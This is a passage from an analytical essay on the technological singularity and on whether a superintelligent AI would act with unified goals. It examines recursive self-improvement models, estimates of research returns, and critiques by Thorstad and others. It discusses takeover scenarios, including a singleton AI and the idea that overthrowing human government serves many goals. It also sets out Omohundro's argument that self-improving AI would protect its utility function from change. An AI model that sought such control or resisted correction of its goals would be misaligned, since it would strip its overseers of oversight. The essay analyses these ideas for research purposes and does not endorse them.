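# The technological singularity and the claim that a superintelligent AI would act without internal conflict

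## The two claims and what they mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress, driven by machines that improve machines, outruns human prediction and control. The usually proposed route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. If each round comes faster than the last, the process is called an intelligence explosion. People expect it to end in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since the 1950s, people have claimed that such a runaway process could happen.

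A separate claim is that the superintelligence would act without internal conflict. Many accounts describe a single agent that steadily pursues one set of goals, without the wavering and infighting seen in people and governments. Writers often conflate the two claims, treating an argument for very fast progress as an argument that the result will be single-minded. A person can hold either claim without the other, and the two rest mostly on different kinds of evidence.

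### Good's inference

The runaway claim got its standard form from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its human makers could. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this passage as the basic argument for a singularity and rebuilds it premise by premise in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010).

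Alan Turing had similar ideas before Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing, who in 1951 thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and expected them to take control at some stage. Good himself had described the intelligence explosion in 1959. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean the idea chiefly as a warning.

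The inference establishes, at most, that the machine *could* design a better one. It leaves open how much better, how soon and at what cost. The definition concerns only ability, so a machine might surpass every human at every intellectual task and still have goals that change often.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described a point where "our models must be discarded". The cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, through AI, computer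 networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also quoted Good's condition, which shorter quotations often omit, that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Since then, the word has come to mean several different things. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the dangers of AI, sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

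Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up later advances, so technology changes faster today than it did 500 years ago. In its strong form, the idea is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict the dates of future advances. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

Vinge's event horizon is the idea that once minds smarter than human ones exist, the future becomes different in kind from anything people have known. In the strong form, that future is wholly unpredictable, because you would have to play as well as a far better chess player to know which move they will make.

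I. J. Good described a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence, which then produces more such technology. In the strong form of this claim, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, denies both that the future is unpredictable and that progress would then speed up. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, found much the same three groups among them, and noted that Vinge's own essay mixes several.

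Sandberg also complained that the name leads people to expect a mathematical singularity, a quantity that goes to infinity, and then to dismiss the subject as unphysical. One version does fit the name. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of the designers' own working time, and the designers are AIs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Physical limits rule this out, as Chalmers says, and Sandberg found few if any people who believed in infinite progress. Chalmers takes the core sense of "singularity" to be the feedback loop, with or without the infinities.

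The loop is also the meaning that researchers can most easily break into parts and study. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, since training a new model takes far less time than building a new chip factory. The open question is whether that loop alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

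### Where the assumption of unity comes in

Three terms recur in the debate about unity. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write answers, plans and computer code. An agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal over many steps and adjusts to what happens. Most current AI agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and history, and a company can run thousands of instances at once.

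Arguments about superintelligent AI tend to assume, with little discussion, that it would be free from internal conflict. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, set out the familiar case for catastrophe in a blog post. AI models become as intelligent as the smartest humans, and then far more so. Superintelligent machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, the result is disaster, because overthrowing human government is a useful step towards many goals, including making paperclips. The step about effectiveness depends on the machine having a single goal that doesn't change. Most work on misalignment (AI pursuing aims that people did not intend) supposes, in Sohl-Dickstein's phrase, that "unlike us, smart AI will not be a hot mess". He doubts this, partly because of a small survey of colleagues.

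A related assumption in safety research is that there will be a single powerful AI system. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), most methods for keeping AI safe are designed for such a system, although general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills. Even if there were only one system, it might not have a single steady purpose, so that is a separate assumption.

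The assumption that a superintelligent AI would act without internal conflict has some theory behind it, which argues that a capable agent would come to have consistent preferences. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence seem to have thought that unity had to be worked for. According to an essay in the magazine Palladium that is hostile to their project, Yudkowsky's institute spent twenty years looking for mathematical designs of agents that would provably keep their values and hold together. That search would be odd if they thought every sufficiently intelligent system had these properties automatically, at least in the form that would make it trustworthy.

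### Four senses of internal conflict

Part of the difficulty is that "internal conflict" covers at least four things:

- Inconsistent preferences: an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, so that a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap around the circle.
- Inconsistent conduct from one attempt to the next: a model receives the same request twice, deletes a file the first time and asks permission the second.
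- Competing parts inside one system: one part pushes to finish a job quickly, another pushes to check it for errors, and the system's behaviour depends on which prevails.
- Disagreement among copies and successors: the "us-west" and "us-east" data centres of a single AI end up in armed conflict, to take an example from the Palladium essay.

An agent can be consistent in one of these senses but not in another. The fruit-swapping agent has circular preferences, but it may make the same trades in the same order every time, so its behavior is consistent across attempts. Copies of an agent can also conflict even when each has consistent preferences. If two instances are both instructed to get as much computing power as possible for themselves, that shared instruction gives them incompatible goals.

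A system's parts can compete without any conflict showing in its behaviour. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, as holding something like a debate among several points of view. They attribute the models' greater accuracy on hard problems to this debate. The essay is short and relies on an earlier study in which Evans and Agüera y Arcas took part, but if the finding holds, some conflict among the parts makes the whole system more dependable.

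Evidence about one sense does not transfer to another without further argument. Sohl-Dickstein's main observation about language models was that when they misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a rival goal. Instead, their behaviour is ill-conceived and varies with small changes in wording or with the random numbers used to generate an answer. This impression, formed on earlier models than today's, concerns inconsistency between attempts, so it gives little reason to expect conflict between two data centres.

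### Why neither claim implies the other

Good's inference requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines. A research institute full of rivalries can be good at designing things, and the inference doesn't rule out an AI of the same sort. Evans and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion of this kind and think the picture of it as one titanic mind is "almost certainly wrong". In their account, agents split into copies, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results, and intelligence grows the way a city does, with conflict as one of its resources. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) likewise sets its analysis in a virtual society of interacting agents who construct the next, more intelligent generation. Vinge remarked in a parenthesis that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", the title of a book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, "with some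 very competent components". These examples show that people can describe an explosion without unity in some detail and without contradiction, which is all that logical independence requires, but they are not evidence that a divided system *would* improve itself quickly.

An AI could also act without internal conflict and never start a singularity. A chess program pursues checkmate in every game but never designs a better chess program. A far more capable agent with a single set of goals might also leave its own design alone, perhaps because it could not be sure a successor would share those goals. Chalmers lists disinclination among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion.

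Repeated self-improvement may still affect how much internal conflict an AI has. It might resolve the AI's conflicts, or it might multiply them by producing more parts, copies and successors that can disagree.

### Why the takeover scenario needs both

The end state that worries people most is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy from outside or within. Either a world government without any AI or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine could be a singleton.

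For a single AI to reach that position by the usual route, runaway progress must first give it a lead that no rival can close. It must then use that lead for one purpose, both during the takeover and afterwards. Without runaway progress, even a single-minded AI faces rivals of about its own strength and people who can still switch it off. An AI that has the lead but lacks unity is enormously powerful but has no settled project. The Palladium essay argues for this second possibility. It accepts that AI can improve itself, but denies that any mind or state can fully unify itself, and expects the factions inside a would-be ruler to turn on one another. Such disunity would not necessarily make humans safe. The essay allows that such a future could be "incompatible with natural humanity", and Sohl-Dickstein, who expects incoherent AI to cause harm more like industrial accidents, still counts those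 accidents as a risk.

It is harder to say how much unity a takeover needs, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great many agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a singleton need only behave "roughly like a coherent agent". Sohl-Dickstein, although a sceptic, concedes something similar by treating an entity's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, effectiveness still rises fivefold. A rather divided AI could therefore still pose the danger of a takeover if its capability grew enough. A critic who wants to rule this out has to show that conflict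 would grow about as fast as capability, or that it would extend to the decisions about taking control, and not just that perfect unity is impossible.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The relevant evidence for the singularity claim is about rates of progress. Economic theory models how research effort turns into progress and when the returns shrink. Measurements inside AI companies can show how much AI already speeds up the work of building AI. Neither is much evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would act without internal conflict, since an AI might double its makers' output even if parts of it were in conflict with each other.

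The claim that a superintelligent AI would act without internal conflict needs different evidence from the singularity claim, and the evidence depends on the kind of conflict meant. Mathematical arguments about rational choice concern inconsistent preferences and apply to idealised agents. Controlled experiments can measure inconsistency between attempts in existing models by giving a model the same task many times and counting how often its answer changes. The nearest thing to evidence on whether copies would disagree is how groups of agents behave in actual use. All these observations come from systems short of superintelligence, so extending them to a superintelligent AI depends on theory. Surveys can cover either claim, but they record opinions, which are worth more when respondents have had something to observe.

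## The argument that self-improvement could run away

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is short enough to hide its assumptions, so Chalmers rebuilt it in steps that a critic can reject one at a time. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

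1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will arrive before too long. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much slower than most advocates predicted.

Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a legal ban, and an AI+ that declines to build a successor. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because, if it covered anything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines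 would choose to stop.

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such a simulation would count as AI because he measures intelligence by behaviour and leaves consciousness aside. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. A critic could reply that the brain isn't a machine, or that evolution needed enormous luck. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

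Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's language models with machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

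### The premise that carries the weight

Premise 3 depends on each machine building a more intelligent one. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and each machine builds another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes about 49 generations.

The chain works only if each gain carries over in full to the next generation. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would be more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain would level off at about 21%.

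Chalmers's positive case for the thesis is fairly thin. He says that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is Turing, who gave us the computer, while the average person has designed nothing comparable. But this compares two people at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the tenth generation of machines would gain as much from its advantage as the first did. He also says that if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. A journal later gathered 26 contributions on his article, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on this thesis.

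The argument needs proportionality to hold only in one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It can rely on an ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, as long as increasing it also improves abilities that people care about, such as doing science. This version avoids the long dispute about what intelligence tests measure, but it adds another way for the argument to fail, since programming ability might rise sharply while scientific judgement barely improves.

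The proportionality thesis also leaves out time. Each generation might be 10% better than the last but take twice as long to develop. To say whether the process runs away, you need a model of its speed.

### A growth model of the loop

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research turns into technology. Let A be the level of software, meaning how efficiently it uses computing power. If A doubles, an AI developer needs half the computing power to reach a given level of capability. Let L be the amount of research labour and k a constant. Then the speed at which A rises is

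dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many people get less than twice as much done. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero means that the percentage growth rate falls over time. The loop closes when AI does the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the step. The amount of AI labour equals computing power C multiplied by software efficiency A, because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Put C · A in place of L, hold C fixed, and divide both sides by A:

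proportional growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

Better software therefore does two opposing things. It enlarges the workforce, which raises growth through λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which lowers growth through β. The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is the return to research: the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of A comes faster than the one before. At exactly 1, doublings arrive at a constant pace, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise usually has a different value.)

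When β is 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last if λ is above 1, and more time if λ is below 1. If the first doubling takes 6 months and λ is 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next takes 6 ÷ 1.15 = 5.2 months. If λ is 0.7 instead, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, so the next takes 7.4 months.

| | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 1 (r = 1) | λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) |
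|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 6 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 6 | 11.2 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 6 | 13.8 |
| First 20 together (a millionfold gain) | 43 months | 10 years | 136 years |
| All doublings together | about 46 months | no limit | no limit |

In the right-hand column, where r is 0.7, the doublings never stop, so the machines eventually pass any given level, provided that nothing else intervenes. But they don't do so "soon after", as Chalmers claims.

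The value λ = 1.2 is an illustration, and it is higher than economists usually assume. They usually take λ to be at most 1, since a value above 1 means that researchers make one another more productive. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 also give r = 1.2, but the growth rate then depends on A^0.1, so acceleration is gentler. The first five doublings take 6, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9 and 4.5 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 90 months.

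In the model, A measures efficiency, so the quantity of AI labour grows while its quality stays the same. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion, and treats it as something like a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But a million times more labour of the same quality might still not be enough to do some things.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

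In the first column of the table, infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months, so the equation gives an infinite A at that date, as in the earlier example of computing speed. The equation has no term for the size of the Earth or the time needed to train a model, so nothing in it can stop the process. According to Ord, people who use these models expect the curve to fit some stretch of real progress but to stop fitting before the critical date.

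The pattern might not hold for the later doublings. The 20th doubling in that column takes about 13 days and the 30th about three, while training a large model from scratch takes months. For the pattern to continue, each training run would have to bring several doublings at once, or developers would have to find ways to improve a model without retraining it.

Ord includes this delay in the mathematics by treating progress as a series of discrete steps. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. A can then grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. For that to happen, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Halving the generation time on each trip, from one year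 to half a year to a quarter and so on, would be fast enough, but times of one year, a half, a third and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the surrounding program that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

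Evidence of acceleration is therefore not enough to show that A is heading for infinity at a definite date. In the simple model, a rising growth rate always means that it is. But suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by the same amount each month, capability would grow very fast but remain finite at every date.

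### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r directly for AI research. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort, which is valid if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) judged from evidence of this kind that r could be above 1, in which case the feedback loop would overcome diminishing returns. They drew heavily on an earlier survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of methods for estimating how research effort produces ideas, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden guessed, with the help of a model, that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and gave about a 20% chance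 of it compressing more than ten years into that time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists and AI researchers, puts r, the ratio of output growth to input growth, at about 1. It combines one estimate that software efficiency (the output) triples each year with evidence that staff and computing power at leading companies (the inputs) have also roughly tripled each year.

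This is exactly the borderline, and the inputs are too uncertain to say which side of it we are on. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of software progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly gain in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Whitfill and colleagues put it at 3.5-fold across the whole process of building a model, and Ho, in 2026, put it at tenfold. If research effort triples each year in every case, these figures imply the following values of r:

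| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 |

The range runs from a loop that fades to one that accelerates sharply. Research effort is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI assistants. The last of these has been changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A faster rise in effort means a lower r than the older figures imply, unless software progress has sped up to match.

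### How strong the loop is now

In the simple model, AI does all the research, so doubling A doubles the workforce. Today AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current loop could produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up without any increase in staff or chips.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models' results on many different tests onto one scale. Across past models, multiplying computing power by about 2.7 has gone with a rise of roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency does the same. That rise makes research more productive, and for the loop to sustain itself, the extra research must bring at least another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. If r is 1, each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company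 Anthropic, scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so the test is whether switching from one to the other made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score makes engineers 9% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. More recently, engineers at Anthropic estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. On these figures, each trip around the loop returns a little under 0.6 of what went in, and acceleration requires a return of 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

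The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they say, because it is the engineers' own guess. It also covers only labour, which is just one input to research. For both reasons, the loop is weaker than the 9% figure suggests.

But the 9% is an average, and AI was probably much more useful to researchers at the end of the period than at the beginning. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent return would be right at the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If Ho's tenfold estimate of software progress is correct and the other figures hold, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If the 2.5-fold estimate is correct, it rises to about 18%. So I wouldn't put much weight on 9% being below the 15% threshold. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the researchers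 who did the calibration call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a good measurement would describe only how strong the feedback loop is now. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder to get a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up. Progress could also be fast while the number was below 1, for instance because companies were buying more chips. Rising difficulty could later bring the number back below 1.

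### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained case against the runaway claim. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the claim rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of it fail. The hypothesis he disputes is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement. This growth would quickly make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and cause a break in human history. Because his objections are to this specific hypothesis, someone could accept all of them and still expect AI to compress three years of progress into one.

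One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. The historical evidence for this is strong. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues read the studies of software, including those by Erdil and by Eth and Davidson, as showing the same pattern.

The reply is that the growth model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That difficulty makes β greater than zero, but it prevents an explosion only if β is larger than λ. Better wheat did not directly produce more wheat researchers, so nothing offset the growing difficulty in agriculture, whereas software that can do research enlarges its own workforce. I think this reply succeeds against the general version of the objection, because diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. The remaining dispute is about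 the size of r, which the evidence doesn't settle.

A narrower version of this objection is harder to answer. The estimates of r are based on human researchers, and AI may run into diminishing returns sooner than they do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents can contribute to advanced research on their own but solve only the easier problems. It compares an agent to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the lower branches. A thousand such robots would clear those branches faster, but people would still have to pick the apples at the top. In the growth model, this would mean that doubling AI labour does not double effective research labour.

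Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as the resources behind it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thompson and colleagues found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

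The problem with this evidence is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. A program whose rating rises by 100 points every year is improving linearly by rating and exponentially by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Chalmers had noticed the same problem in his own argument, which, if it works on one measure of intelligence, will almost certainly fail on a logarithmic version of that measure. Statements like "33 million times more intelligent" therefore have no clear meaning without a specified scale. Thorstad's evidence does count against the assumption that more computing power automatically brings proportionate gains on the scales people ordinarily use. It is weaker evidence against the growth model, which measures software by the computing power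 it saves.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. If a company gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

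How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important in a laboratory, and labour then increases 100-fold while computing power stays fixed. Research effort rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no amount of further labour can raise it past double. In that case the feedback loop stalls almost at once, whatever the initial value of r.

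Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used changes in relative prices, because the more easily a company can swap researchers for computing power, the more it will shift its spending when computing power becomes cheap compared with researchers. They fitted the data to two versions of their model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

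One reason is that nobody is sure how big a useful experiment has to be. If ideas that work in small models also work in large ones, researchers can keep testing ideas cheaply, and labour can contribute a lot to progress. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, each one becomes more expensive every year. The data also come from a period when people did almost all the research. A fully automated laboratory would have vastly more labour per chip than any company in the sample, so even a precise estimate might not apply to it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

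Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them as software improves. On this view, experiments don't impose a fixed limit on the loop. This is a good reply if the experiments stay the same size, but if they have to grow, the growth could cancel out the efficiency gains.

Another reply is that the stock of chips won't stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled this economic loop together with the technological one. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent it if automation spread to new tasks fast enough. Much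 of the sceptics' doubt is about whether it would spread that fast. Using more chips also requires buildings, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, a small example of what Chalmers meant by a defeater.

Inputs other than labour and chips can also run short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates, then stalls until AI can improve the remaining part. A process that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once.

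The size of training runs may be a more serious obstacle for a software-only explosion. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large models. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version of this, in which new algorithms improve AI only when there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, if companies stopped buying chips, capabilities would eventually stop rising however good the software became. The real relationship is probably milder, but it still undermines the simple model's assumption that a gain in software is as good as the same gain in hardware at any scale.

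### Physical limits

Both sides accept that computation and energy have physical limits, but they disagree about whether those limits are close enough to matter. Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the greatest possible intelligence, so intelligence far above ours is probably possible. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+.

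An explosion could stop before it reaches the ultimate limits, at any of several lower ceilings that Ord lists. Silicon chips may peak well below what physics allows, and neural networks may peak below what the best possible algorithm could do on the same chips. Training data may lack information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people don't write down. Ord warns against assuming that the result of an explosion would be close to perfectly rational. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) offers formal conditions for ruling a singularity in or out from physical and informational limits, but its results depend on the choice of capability measure, as does the evidence from chess.

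Ord sketches a path he finds plausible given these limits. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then later levels off below some ceiling. No quantity becomes infinite, and an economist looking back might see one period of acceleration between two periods of ordinary growth.

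For people living through it, how far AI advanced before progress levelled off and how long the fast period lasted would matter more than whether growth was technically exponential. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous, because safety research and public institutions might not speed up to match.

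## The argument that a superintelligence would have consistent preferences

The main theoretical case for a superintelligence without internal conflict concerns inconsistent preferences. The AI researcher Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system that can improve itself would try to understand how it works and clarify its goals. It would then express those goals as a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and would try to act like the rational agent of economic theory. He expected almost all such systems to protect that function from change.

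The text of Omohundro's talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a chess program whose makers also want it to play checkers. Before it acts, the program has to decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other. A utility function puts both games on one scale. So in Omohundro's account, a system may well start out with conflicting goals, and it uses the single scale to settle them.

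Omohundro argued that a system whose choices don't fit a utility function has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit, so a system able to rewrite itself would have a motive to remove them.

### A money pump

The standard example of such a vulnerability is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 dollars. A trader offers it C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B, and it pays a dollar each time. It now holds A again and has 97 dollars. After 33 rounds it holds A and has 1 dollar, and the hundredth swap leaves it with C and no money.

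An agent that ranks its options from best to worst can't fall into this trap. If A is worth 3 to it, B 2 and C 1, it will pay to move from C to B and from B to A, and then it will stop. No set of numbers can describe an agent with circular preferences, because C's number would have to be higher than A's, A's higher than B's, and B's higher than C's.

The agent with circular preferences looks foolish partly because it doesn't foresee the next offer. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a money pump more strictly, so that the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. A far-sighted agent could refuse the first swap, but it would then keep A despite preferring C, so it would save its money only by acting against one of its own preferences.

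### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies exactly which preferences a utility function can describe. It deals with lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a critique of how AI safety writers use such results. In plain words they are:

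- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either it prefers one of them or it is indifferent between them.
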